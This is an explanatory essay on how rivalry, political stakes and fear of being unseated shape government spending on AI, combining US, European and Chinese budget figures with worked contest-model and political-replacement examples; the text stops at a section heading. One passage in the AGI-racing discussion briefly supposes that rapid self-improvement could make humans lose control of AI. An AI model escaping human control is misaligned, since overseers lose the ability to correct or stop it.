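# How governments' strategic incentives shape public investment in AI capability

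## What governments buy when they invest in AI, and how much they spend

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on expensive inputs: specialised chips, the data centres that house them, electricity, data, and people who know how to build and use the systems. Private companies pay for most of these, but governments also fund research, buy software and weapons, build computing centres, and subsidise or part-own firms. In return they get public AI capability, meaning what a government can do with AI systems, computing power, data and staff that it owns, funds or can reliably call on.

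Governments have some ordinary reasons to spend heavily on AI, such as improving hospitals and speeding up science. Other reasons concern power. A government may fear that a foreign state will gain a military edge from AI, or it may want to use AI to monitor opponents at home. It may also hold back for reasons that have little to do with saving money. AI may strengthen its enemies, firms may build it without public money, or the legislature may refuse to fund it.

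To weigh these motives against each other, we need to know roughly what governments buy and how much they spend, but the available figures are poor. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an economists' volume on AI and politics, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues acknowledge how little data the field has.

### What each kind of spending gives a government

A research grant pays a university or hospital to study something. The government gets knowledge and trained people, but rarely a working system. Researchers usually publish their results, so everyone else gets the knowledge too.

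Procurement gives a government a product or service it can use now, but the supplier often keeps the underlying technology and may attach conditions. Early in 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let its tools be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the US defense secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, 2026).

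Defence programmes combine research, purchases, training and logistics, often in secret. They give a government forces that it commands directly. They also make AI spending hard to isolate, because which parts count as AI investment is a matter of judgement. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), includes $53.6 billion for drones, of which only $4.5 billion goes to the software and control systems that let drones work together. Another $14.4 billion is for defending against drones, and $13.5 billion is for logistics.

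Public computing means data centres and supercomputers that the state owns or shares. Ownership lets a state decide who uses the machines and for what, and leaves it less exposed if a foreign cloud company withdraws its service. Public computing is the most visible part of what governments call sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build or run with infrastructure, data and firms under its own control. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), tracks state-backed AI supercomputers. Europe and Central Asia went from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, when North America had 41 and China had 85. A modest university cluster and a giant one each count as one machine in these totals. Countries without large AI firms of their own often rely on national funds or on partnerships with foreign suppliers such as the chip designer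 Nvidia.

Subsidies, such as tax breaks, cheap loans and vouchers, lower the cost of AI for others. Several Chinese local governments issue "compute vouchers" for buying computing power. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports that these cover on average 10 to 30 percent of a purchase. The government gets a larger domestic industry, but no automatic right to use what that industry makes.

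An equity stake makes the government a part-owner of the firm. It shares in the profits and, if the stake is big enough, may have some say in what the firm does. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) lists three ways the Trump administration coordinates the AI market: taking stakes in key firms of the AI supply chain, taking on part of the risk of building data centres, and opening new markets for American AI infrastructure.

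### The American and European record

Stanford HAI searched US federal award records and found about $20.4 billion of AI-related spending from 2013 to 2024. It divides the spending into grants, contracts and Other Transaction Agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules.

| US federal AI awards | Grants | Contracts | Other Transaction Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 2013–24 | $15.9 billion | $3.9 billion | $0.65 billion |
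| 2024 alone | $5.05 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.12 billion |
| Number of awards, 2013–24 | 22,364 | 3,347 | 185 |
| Median award | $304,000 | $150,000 | $1.0 million |

The Defense Department supplied 74.1% of the $810 million that went out through contracts and Other Transaction Agreements in 2024. But most of the recorded spending that year went out as grants, and Defense supplied only about 2% of that money. Overall, Defense accounted for roughly an eighth of the recorded 2024 spending, while grants from the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation accounted for about two-thirds. On this evidence, American public investment in AI up to 2024 was mostly civilian science.

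The same survey records about $3.7 billion in spending for Europe, including the United Kingdom, over the same twelve years. Britain accounts for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. The European total excludes grants, which Stanford HAI could not collect systematically, while grants make up most of the American total, so the gap of more than five to one between the totals is not a like-for-like comparison. Without grants, the American figure falls to about $4.6 billion.

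Even then, the American and European figures measure different things. The American figure is the total of obligations, which are sums that agencies have legally committed. Many European contracts are umbrella arrangements, under which an authority sets a maximum and then places orders over time. The records typically show the maximum, so a European government may have spent much less than the recorded amount. Stanford HAI presents the two regions separately for this reason.

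Denford and colleagues collected US federal contracts whose description contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 1,743 contracts for September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, and the potential value is $91.8 billion, nearly thirteen times as much, if agencies order everything the contracts allow. Defense accounts for 98.9% of the potential value.

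Their earlier counts don't match Stanford HAI's either. They found $261 million obligated between October 2016 and January 2022, while the Stanford series had reached about $2 billion in contracts by the end of 2021. Keyword searches miss contracts that involve AI without mentioning it and include some that mention it only in passing. Both sources show spending rising steeply, with Defense as the main buyer, but they don't establish the level to within a factor of two.

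Some spending falls outside all these counts. Public award records leave out classified contracts, which probably matter most where governments' strategic motives are strongest. The counts also exclude loans, tax breaks, equity stakes and the salaries of government staff who build or run AI systems, and none of them covers China.

### The 2027 defence request

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the US Department of War asked for $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", more than twice the twelve-year total that Stanford HAI found for federal AI awards of every kind. The money would pay for government-owned computing, some contractor-run facilities, regional centres in the United States and abroad, and container-sized units for use in the field. The department says that buying chips in scattered clusters, as each need comes up, wastes money. The plan includes $4.2 billion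 for a procurement line that received nothing in the two previous budgets, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*.

The size of the total AI request depends on which budget lines are counted. The lines with AI in their name total $48.9 billion, including $2.4 billion whose details are classified. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control combined. It described the $46 billion as a multi-year effort, so that figure may not be annual. The department's own heading, which also includes drones, totals $102.5 billion. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that funding for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group alone would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year, with only $1 billion of that in the regular budget.

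None of this money has been spent yet, and much of it may never be. The administration put the whole $102.5 billion into a separate bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. In early December 2026, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that this bill would probably not pass, though he still hoped to find the money through "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The two chambers had also not agreed on the overall totals for the year, and the government would shut down on December 11 if they failed to act, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

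Senators had meanwhile written their own version, which moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The $3 billion is a small fraction of what the Pentagon wanted for the group.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects mainly to how the weapons are paid for, rather than to the weapons themselves. The committee argues that one-off money doesn't give companies the steady demand they need to justify investing. It adds that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress granted it. Headlines about government AI spending tend to report requests, but a grant of money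 by Congress, a signed contract and a working data centre are separate events, sometimes years apart.

### China's state spending

China has no equivalent of the federal award records, and the best available figure is a bank's forecast. Bank of America expected Chinese capital spending on AI to reach 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) in 2025, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *China's AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025). The government's share would be up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion), according to Tech Wire Asia, though this is better read as a plausible ceiling than as a measurement.

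A more recent figure is of a similar order of magnitude. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a Chinese plan for a national network of data centres costing 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, or roughly $60 billion a year. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, noted that officials had projected the same sum in January 2025. At that time they described it as the total investment the build-out would drive, which need not all be state money.

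Much Chinese state money reaches AI through government guidance funds, which ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes as a way to steer state capital towards industrial goals. These funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz's summary of the Stanford survey. Stanford HAI notes that China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies in 2025. Other support includes the local vouchers and reported plans for up to 500 billion yuan in extra chip subsidies, which MERICS connects with the aim of self-reliance.

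Adding these figures up would be a mistake because some span many years, some cover much more than AI, and the same yuan can be counted once in a fund and again when it is spent on a data centre.

Recorded Future, a security company, judged in 2025 that China's government likely outspends America's on AI, even with American state governments included. That seems right for the years on record, since China's $56 billion is nearly ten times the $5.9 billion of American awards in 2024. But the Chinese figure covers many kinds of capital spending and the American figure only grants and contracts, so the true ratio could be much smaller. If Congress funded the $46 billion request within a single year, most of the gap would close.

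### Private money

Both governments spend little on AI compared with American companies. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) reports a consensus among analysts that the largest US cloud and technology firms will make about $800 billion of capital investments in 2026. The bank notes that not all of this is for AI, and the figure omits privately held companies and firms outside the United States. Stanford HAI instead counts the money that investors put into AI companies, which in 2025 was $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China. US federal AI awards in 2024 came to about 2% of that $285.9 billion.

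China's companies also spend far less than America's on infrastructure. Goldman Sachs estimated in late 2025 that leading Chinese internet firms would invest more than $70 billion in AI in 2026, 15 to 20 percent of the forecast for American firms at the time, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

So a low public budget does not necessarily mean low public capability. The US government can rent computing power and models that it never paid to develop, as long as their owners are willing to rent them out. But the definition of public AI capability also requires reliability, so a government that doubts whether firms will serve it in a crisis has a reason to build its own data centres even when renting is cheaper.

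### Who decides, and against whom

The incumbent is the person, party or elite that holds government power and decides on the investment, such as a US president and the president's party in Congress, or the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. A rival is anyone who could take power or advantage from the incumbent. Rivals can be foreign, as China is for the United States, or domestic, such as an opposition party ahead of an election or a group of officers planning a coup. The same purchase can help against both kinds of rival, since facial recognition software is useful to both an army and a secret police force.

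How hard an incumbent will fight depends on its stake: the value to it of keeping power or advantage, minus the value of its position after losing it. A prime minister who can expect a pension and a book contract after defeat has a smaller stake than a dictator who can expect prison, even if both enjoy office equally. (In a contest model, which turns each side's spending into a chance of winning, the stake is the prize.)

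An incumbent with a large stake may still be unable to spend. In a constrained state, rulers need the consent of legislatures, courts, voters or independent firms to spend money and use power. In the United States, for example, Congress had still not given the president the $46 billion for AI infrastructure two months into the fiscal year. An autocracy is a state whose rulers face few independent checks and whose voters cannot remove them in free elections. China's leaders, for instance, can commit to a five-year data-centre programme without winning over an opposition party.

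## A contest model of the decision to invest

When a government buys AI to stay ahead of a rival, the return depends heavily on what the rival buys. Ten large data centres may be overwhelming against a country with one but of very little use against a country with a hundred. The return barely depends on other governments' purchases when the aim is to improve the country's own hospitals.

Economists analyse this kind of problem with contest models, in which each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize and neither side gets its spending back. *The theory of contests*, a survey by Corchón, applies these models to elections, lawsuits, lobbying and war. Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known version in 1980, in a paper reprinted as *Efficient Rent Seeking* (2001). He was studying rent-seeking, which means spending money to win a privilege such as a state-granted monopoly.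 He argued that the competitors' combined spending need not equal the value of the privilege, although other economists had mostly assumed it would.

Tullock also had wider uses in mind for his model. Sorokin and Matros (2026) point out in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* that he wrote of a setting with "much resemblance to a court trial or, indeed, to any other two-party conflict". AI investment can fit that description, but nobody has estimated the model from government AI budgets, so it is best treated as an illustration, with made-up numbers, of how a government's incentives interact.

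### The best response to a rival's spending

Suppose the government buys x units of AI capability and its rival buys y. A contest success function is the formula that turns the two sides' spending into chances of winning. In Tullock's simplest version, the government's chance is its share of the total:

chance of winning = x / (x + y)

If the government spends 30 units and the other side spends 10, the government wins three times out of four. If neither side spends anything, each has an even chance. One justification for the formula treats each unit as an independent attempt at a breakthrough, with the best attempt winning the prize. If every attempt is equally likely to be the best, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the attempts. *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) sets out a version of this argument.

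The prize is the government's stake, V, which already leaves out whatever it would keep after losing. Each unit costs c, which should include whatever the money could have achieved elsewhere. The government's expected gain over simply losing is therefore

V · x/(x + y) − c · x

To find the best x, compare what one more unit is worth with what it costs. A small increase in x raises the chance of winning at the rate y/(x + y)², which is the derivative of x/(x + y). Multiplying by V gives the value of the extra unit, and the government should keep buying until that value has fallen to c:

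V · y/(x + y)² = c

Rearranging gives (x + y)² = Vy/c. Taking the square root and subtracting y gives the best response:

x = √(Vy/c) − y

This is a maximum because each further unit is worth less than the one before. The formula reaches zero when y = V/c, and from that point on the government does best to spend nothing. With V = 100 and c = 1, the results are:

| Rival's spending | Government's best response | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
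|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 49 | 21 | 30% | 9 |
| 81 | 9 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As the rival spends more, the government's best reply is to raise its own spending at first and then to cut it. Its spending peaks when the rival spends V/4c, here 25, which is also the point where the two sides spend the same amount. The government's payoff falls throughout the table, so a stronger rival always leaves it worse off. A government that fails to match a rival's build-up may therefore care a great deal about losing but think that more money would no longer help enough.

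A larger stake raises spending. If the rival spends 25 and V rises from 100 to 144, the government's best response rises from 25 to √(144 × 25) − 25 = 35, and it now stays in the contest until the rival spends 144. So the dictator facing prison should outspend the prime minister with a pension, given the same rival and costs. Higher costs reduce spending, and only the ratio V/c matters. Legislatures, courts and other constraints can enter the model as a higher c or a smaller V.

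### Why leaders and laggards respond differently

A government that spends 16 against a rival's 4 wins 80% of the time. One more unit would cost 1 and raise its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is also worth 1. If the rival raises its spending to 9, the government's lead is less secure, and an extra unit adds about 1.4 points. The government then gains by spending more until the return on an extra unit falls back to 1, which happens when it spends 21.

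A government that spends 21 against a rival's 49 also gains about one point from an extra unit. If the rival raises its spending to 81, the extra unit adds only 0.8 points, because the government is now far behind and one more unit barely narrows the gap. The government saves money by cutting its spending to 9.

An increase in the rival's spending changes the return on the government's next unit of spending in proportion to (x − y)/(x + y)³, so the return rises if the government is outspending its rival and falls if it is being outspent. Kirkegaard traces the result to the economist Avinash Dixit and finds the same hump-shaped response in a wide family of contests, as long as both sides turn effort into results in the same way. If their technologies differ, the favourite may not spend more in response to a stronger rival. That could matter for AI, where one country may have better chips and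 another cheaper electricity.

Under Tullock's formula, a leader's extra spending always makes the laggard's spending less effective. Sorokin and Matros prove this and then construct a different formula in which the effect can go either way. In their example of a patent race, strong patents discourage the trailing firm, while easy imitation lets it build on the leader's research. The model's prediction that laggards give up therefore depends partly on the choice of formula, and it is least reliable where AI advances spread quickly to rivals.

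### When both sides choose

So far the rival's spending has been fixed, but the rival faces the same decision. An equilibrium is a pair of spending levels, each a best response to the other.

With equal stakes and costs, the two sides spend the same amount. Putting y = x into the government's condition gives V/(4x) = c, so x = V/(4c), or 25 each. Together they spend 50 on a prize worth 100, and each expects a payoff of 25. If both spent nothing, each would have the same even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 50. But neither can safely stop alone, because a side that spends nothing is certain to lose to one that spends anything.

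If the government's stake is 200 and the rival's stays at 100, the two conditions are 200y/(x + y)² = 1 and 100x/(x + y)² = 1. Dividing one by the other gives x = 2y, and substituting back gives 44.4 for the government and 22.2 for the rival. The government wins two times in three. Corchón's general formula for unequal contests gives the same figures.

The rival spends less than the 25 it spent in the equal contest, although its own stake has not changed, because the extra spending it faces discourages it. Kirkegaard distinguishes this from what happens when the weaker side gets weaker. If the government's stake is 100 and the rival's falls to 50, the government's spending falls to 22.2 and the rival's to 11.1. A gap in stakes can therefore raise or lower total spending, depending on whether one side's stake rose or the other's fell.

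Although the government wins more often, the contest leaves it worse off. With a stake of 200, its expected payoff is 88.9, less than the 100 it would get from an even chance of winning without spending anything. Corchón calculates that the side with the larger stake gains from having a contest only if its stake is more than about 2.4 times its opponent's.

### How decisive is AI?

In the simple formula, a side that spends twice as much as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Some contests are much more lopsided than that. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, analyses a more general form of Tullock's formula that allows for this:

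chance of winning = xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

The exponent r measures decisiveness, or how strongly a spending advantage raises the chance of winning. Hirshleifer calls it the "mass effect parameter". A side that spends twice as much as its opponent has a 59% chance of winning when r is 0.5, 67% when r is 1, 80% when r is 2, and 89% when r is 3. As r increases, the bigger spender's chance of winning approaches 100%. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with r above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with r below 1 "poor-rewarding".

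Two equal sides each spend more when the contest is more decisive, meaning r is higher. When both invest x, an extra unit adds r/(4x) to a side's chance of winning, so each spends rV/(4c). With V = 100 and c = 1, each spends 12.5 when r is 0.5, 25 when r is 1, and 50 when r is 2. At r = 2, their combined spending equals the full value of the prize, and each expects to gain nothing. The formula fails above r = 2 because each side would lose money on average and would rather drop out. But if one did, the other could win with almost no spending, and the first would then want to re-enter. No fixed pair of budgets is therefore stable, and in theory both sides randomise how much they spend.

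Unequal contests reach this breaking point at a lower r. With stakes of 200 and 100, the weaker side's expected payoff falls to zero when r is about 1.4. A highly decisive technology therefore has its strongest effect on spending when rivals are close, and it may lead a government far behind the leader not to compete.

People who expect AI to be decisive usually argue that a lead will grow over time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that if AI systems rapidly improve their successors, a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and far superior ones. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a simulation study from the American research institute, describes two slower ways a lead could grow. Using AI generates data that improves it, and the profits pay for more computing infrastructure.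 In some simulations, these feedbacks turned a modest lead into extreme economic dominance. In others, the follower caught up because the technology spread or investment took time to have an effect.

Recent evidence suggests a lower r. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, yet it had not opened a durable lead in capability. In the simple formula, spending ten times as much as a rival gives a 91% chance of winning if r = 1, but only 64% if r = 0.25. The comparison is loose, because a gap in model quality is not the same as winning a contest for power, and followers may have benefited from the leader's research.

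In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give several reasons why a lead might not be worth much. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.) A state might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals, rather than just one, to dominate them. Followers can steal the leader's model or train their own on its outputs. A frightened rival can sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres. Military power also depends on how many weapons a country can make, which better software won't quickly change. A rival with nuclear weapons could still deter an attack unless the lead was large enough to undermine its arsenal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that rapid self-improvement could produce a very large lead, but add that it would make losing control of the AI more likely, in which case no state would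 have the advantage.

I.e., r is not a fixed property of "AI".

It depends on how fast advances spread, how well labs guard their models, and what the rival has to fall back on. An OpenAI paper on international security lists similar factors, including capability thresholds that upset deterrence, the resources a country needs to keep up, and the routes by which advances spread.

Nobody has measured r for AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a contest model of competing AI companies, includes a similar parameter, but Gan chose its value to match an assumption that the companies devote half their computing power to research. The case for a high r rests mainly on forecasts and simulations, while the case for a low r rests mainly on a few years in which followers kept up with the leader. Those years seem to me the better guide to present budgets, but they would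 be a poor guide if AI began to speed up its own development much more for the leader than for everyone else.

Governments act on what they believe r to be, so a mistaken belief in a high r would raise spending just as much as a correct one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, describe an all-out race to AGI as driven by the expectation that the first state to get there will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

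Decisiveness is also distinct from the size of the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two competing countries, has one parameter for how much better off the winner is than the loser and another for technological uncertainty. When uncertainty is low, a tiny lead guarantees victory, even if victory isn't worth much.

### Does every government have to compete?

With Tullock's formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything to a side that spends a penny. Hirshleifer thought this a serious flaw, because it means that two rivals can never both choose to spend nothing, and in the real world they sometimes do. He proposed making the outcome depend on the difference between the two sides' spending:

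chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms and k is the decisiveness parameter. A side that spends nothing still has some chance of success. With k = 0.04 and stakes of 100 each, the first unit of spending raises a side's chance by one percentage point, which just covers its cost. Neither side gains by spending first, so both spend nothing and each has an expected payoff of 50. If one side's stake is 400 and the other's is 100, the side with the larger stake spends about 66, and the other spends nothing and has a 7% chance of success.

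Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio formula suits a battle on open ground with full information, while the difference formula suits conflicts where there are places to hide, information is poor and the victors are tired. Most rivalries over AI are closer to the second case. A small country that buys no advanced AI doesn't lose its independence as a result, and an opposition party without any AI can still win an election.

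*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas 1996) derives the assumptions behind each formula. Both assume that the contest between any two sides doesn't depend on third parties. The ratio formula also assumes that only proportions matter, so $2 billion against $1 billion gives the same odds as $200 billion against $100 billion. The difference formula assumes instead that only the gap matters, so a $1 billion lead is worth as much at either scale. Corchón objects that the difference formula makes the odds depend on the unit of measurement, unless k is adjusted to match. He also doubts the third-party assumption, since a team's chance of finishing above another in a sports league can depend on whether a third team takes part. Neither formula is obviously right for AI. The ratio formula is easier to solve, but its least reliable prediction is that everyone spends something.

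### Commitment and repeated rounds

In the basic model, both sides choose their spending once, simultaneously, but governments usually announce programmes, watch each other and revise their plans. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, examined what happens when one side can commit before the other moves. A favourite that moves first commits to more than it would have spent in a simultaneous contest, and an underdog that moves first commits to less.

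In the example with stakes of 200 and 100, the government does best to spend 100 if it commits first, up from 44.4. The rival then spends nothing, and the government's payoff rises from 88.9 to 100. If the rival commits first, it spends 12.5, down from 22.2. The government faces less of a threat and spends 37.5, and both sides do better than when neither commits first. With equal stakes, each side spends 25 whether or not one of them commits first.

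A government may fund a large public programme to discourage rivals as well as to produce capability, but the programme will discourage them only if they believe the money will be spent. They have more reason to believe this when a data centre is already half built than when the government has only announced a plan that depends on a budget vote.

A longer rivalry can also consist of several rounds. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) models a series of battles whose history determines the final winner. In a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, with Tullock's simple formula in each round, solving backwards from the last round shows that each side spends about 16 in the first. The winner of that round then spends about 14 in the second and the loser only about 5, because the loser would have to win both remaining rounds and pay for each. If the loser wins the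 second round, the sides are level and each spends 25 in the third. Early setbacks discourage a government even when it could still recover, and spending jumps when a rivalry becomes close.

This example leaves out how AI investment in one round affects the next. Data centres and trained staff remain useful, so a leader starts each round with an advantage. But chips age quickly, and a latecomer can buy better ones.

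### Unknown stakes and divided governments

A government seldom knows how much its rival cares or spends, especially when budgets are secret. Suppose the rival is equally likely to spend 9 or 81. The government's best choice is then about 18.6. Uncertainty lowers spending compared with facing a rival certain to spend the average, 45, against which the government would spend 22.1. But it raises spending compared with knowing which rival it faces. The government would then spend 21 against the low spender and 9 against the high spender, an average of 15.

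Sorokin and Matros note that earlier work on Tullock-type contests found no general rule for how private information about costs affects spending. Under their own formula, it lowers spending when a leader's effort holds the laggard back and raises spending when the leader's effort helps the laggard. It would therefore be unwise to assume that secrecy about AI programmes always intensifies a race or that openness always slows it.

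The model also treats a government as one person with one stake. Real governments contain ministries, parties and factions that share the benefits of staying in power and would each prefer that the others pay. Suppose four factions each value power at 100 and contribute voluntarily from their own budgets, against a rival that spends 25. Each faction counts only its own 100, so together they spend 25, the same as a single faction would alone. A leader who could make them act together would count the combined 400 and spend 75.

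Corchón reports that if members find each further contribution more burdensome than the last, a larger group spends more in total, although each member gives less. The result can reverse when members have to divide the prize, because each gets a smaller share in a larger group. National security benefits every faction, while ministerial posts and contracts have to be shared out, so a coalition may find it easier to fund AI for use against a foreign enemy than against a domestic one.

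### When AI is useful anyway

The basic model's last assumption, that AI has no use except to win the contest, is the least realistic. In practice AI may also raise tax revenue, shorten hospital waiting lists or catch fraud.

Suppose each unit of spending brings the government benefits worth 0.36 whether or not it wins. The net cost of a unit falls from 1 to 0.64, and the best response becomes √(Vy/0.64) − y. Against a rival that spends 25, the government now spends 37.5 instead of 25. Against a rival that spends 100, it now spends 25 instead of nothing. These benefits therefore matter most for governments that are behind, because they keep them investing when the contest alone would not justify the cost.

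The result is different if the benefits go to whoever ends up in power. In a domestic contest, extra tax revenue works this way because a new government inherits the tax system. Corchón's model allows the prize to grow with the two sides' efforts. If every unit of effort that either side buys adds 0.36 to a prize that starts at 100, each side spends 39, up from 25. The prize grows to 128, but each side's expected payoff is still 25 because the extra spending cancels the gain from the larger prize. The competing politicians are therefore no better off, though citizens may still benefit from better services.

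Who benefits can also be hard to predict. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, study contests in which the higher spender always wins and spending changes the value of the prize. They find that a side with higher costs and a lower valuation of the prize sometimes gets the larger payoff, and that cutting the weaker side's costs can leave that side worse off.

Each further purchase of AI usually brings a government smaller real benefits, because it will computerise the most wasteful office first. Even with no rivals, it would buy AI until the next unit no longer paid for itself, so the contest explains only what it buys beyond that point. Much of the American spending on health and science grants up to 2024 could have happened without a rival. The same total could come from a frightened government with little use for AI or a secure one with many uses for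 it, so the size of a budget doesn't show how much of it is due to the contest. A better test is whether spending changes when the rival's strength or the government's stake changes and the real benefits stay the same.

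## When rulers hold back because a technology could unseat them

Some rulers have rejected useful technologies for fear of losing power. When the Austrian emperor Francis I received plans for a steam railway in the early nineteenth century, he refused to approve them "lest revolution might come into the country". A contest model leaves out this fear because it assumes that AI capability always helps the side that buys it. A government in the model may decide that another unit isn't worth the money, but it has no reason to fear the technology itself.

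In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that rulers may refuse to allow a useful technology because it would make them easier to replace. They call this the political replacement effect. The name comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, as their 2002 working paper explains. Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Rulers who allow a disruptive technology similarly risk losing power they already hold.

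### The ruler's choice

The model contains citizens, an incumbent ruler and an endless supply of people who would like the ruler's job. Each period runs as follows:

1. A new technology becomes available. It costs nothing to adopt and would multiply the economy's output by α, which is greater than 1.
2. The ruler adopts it or blocks it.
3. Everyone learns how costly it would be to replace the ruler in this period.
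4. The citizens keep the ruler or bring in a new one.
5. A new ruler, if there is one, decides whether to adopt the technology.
6. Whoever is now in power collects taxes.

A ruler who loses office gets nothing from then on. A new ruler always adopts the technology, because they no longer risk removal in that period and a bigger economy yields more tax.

The cost of replacing the ruler, as a share of output, is partly random. It averages μ if the ruler has adopted the technology and γμ if the ruler has blocked it, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of that average. It can be negative if the ruler is so incompetent that the country gains from replacing them. μ measures how entrenched the ruler is, so a low μ means strong political competition. γ, which is at least 1, measures how much of the ruler's advantage the technology would destroy. If γ is 3, a ruler who blocks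 has, on average, three times the advantage of one who adopts.

Citizens who already have the technology gain nothing from a new ruler, so they replace the current one only if the cost of doing so is below zero. A ruler who adopts the technology therefore survives with probability ½ + μ. Citizens without the technology would get it from a new ruler, so they replace the current one if the cost is below α − 1, the extra output the technology brings. Blocking thus preserves the ruler's advantage but gives citizens a reason to want a replacement, and a ruler who blocks survives with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Neither probability can go below 0 or above 1.

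A ruler who adopts and survives has an economy α times as large to tax. Blocking therefore pays when

½ + γμ − (α − 1) > α(½ + μ)

which rearranges to

γ > α + 3(α − 1)/(2μ)

A ruler never blocks a technology that does no political damage (γ = 1). Rulers are most likely to block technologies with modest benefits, because when α is barely above 1, even slight political damage is enough to lead a ruler to block the technology.

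A planner who cared only about output would always adopt the technology. In principle, citizens could offer the ruler a share of the gains in return for allowing it, but a ruler who later lost power could not make them pay. Acemoglu and Robinson use this point against older theories in which people block a technology because it would ruin their businesses. If those people were sure of keeping political power, they could allow the technology and tax the winners.

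### Why blocking is likeliest in the middle

The table is for a technology that raises output by 10% (α = 1.1). Adopting it would reduce the advantage the ruler has when blocking it by two-thirds (γ = 3). The last two columns show the ruler's chance of survival multiplied by the size of the economy, which is 1 without the technology.

| Entrenchment (μ) | Survival if ruler adopts | Survival if ruler blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking |
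|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 55% | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |

A ruler with no advantage over challengers has none to lose by adopting a new technology. Adoption is more profitable than refusal, and it is also safer, because citizens who miss out on the extra output are more likely to bring in someone who will provide it.

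At μ = 0.2, blocking makes the ruler completely safe, while adoption raises output by 10% but brings a 30% risk of removal. At μ = 0.5, the ruler is safe either way, so adoption is the better choice because it makes the economy bigger.

In this example, the ruler blocks the technology when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41. The formula gives the lower limit. There is an upper limit because the ruler's chance of staying in power can't exceed 100%. Once blocking guarantees survival, further entrenchment helps only a ruler who adopts the technology.

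In the model, the ruler most likely to block a useful technology is one who is fairly safe now but might not be after it is adopted. A dictator with no serious challengers should welcome the technology, as should a prime minister facing a close election, so the model doesn't imply that autocracies block technology and democracies adopt it.

Acemoglu and Robinson admit that a single number, μ, is a crude measure of political competition. A junta that fears a coup and a party that fears the next election could have the same μ, although they face different dangers. Acemoglu and Robinson wanted a model that covered both insurrections and party competition, but knew of none.

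### How a technology weakens a ruler

If γ were always 1, rulers would never block new technology, so the theory depends on new technology eroding a ruler's advantage. Acemoglu and Robinson give three reasons to think it does.

New technology often enriches people outside the ruling group, who can spend the money on a bid for power. In the contest model, a ruler who supports the technology therefore helps fund the rival's effort.

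A new technology can also make threats harder to locate. Suppose a ruler has 12 battalions and 12 provinces, and knows that three of the provinces are rebellious. The ruler sends four battalions to each of those three. If a new industry changes who is angry and where they live, the ruler no longer knows which provinces to watch and has to put one battalion in each. There may still be only three rebellious provinces, but each now faces one battalion instead of four.

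The third reason is that rulers have survived a selection process. A general who took power by winning over landowners is evidently good at dealing with them, but may be no better than anyone else at dealing with factory workers.

### What larger stakes and foreign threats change

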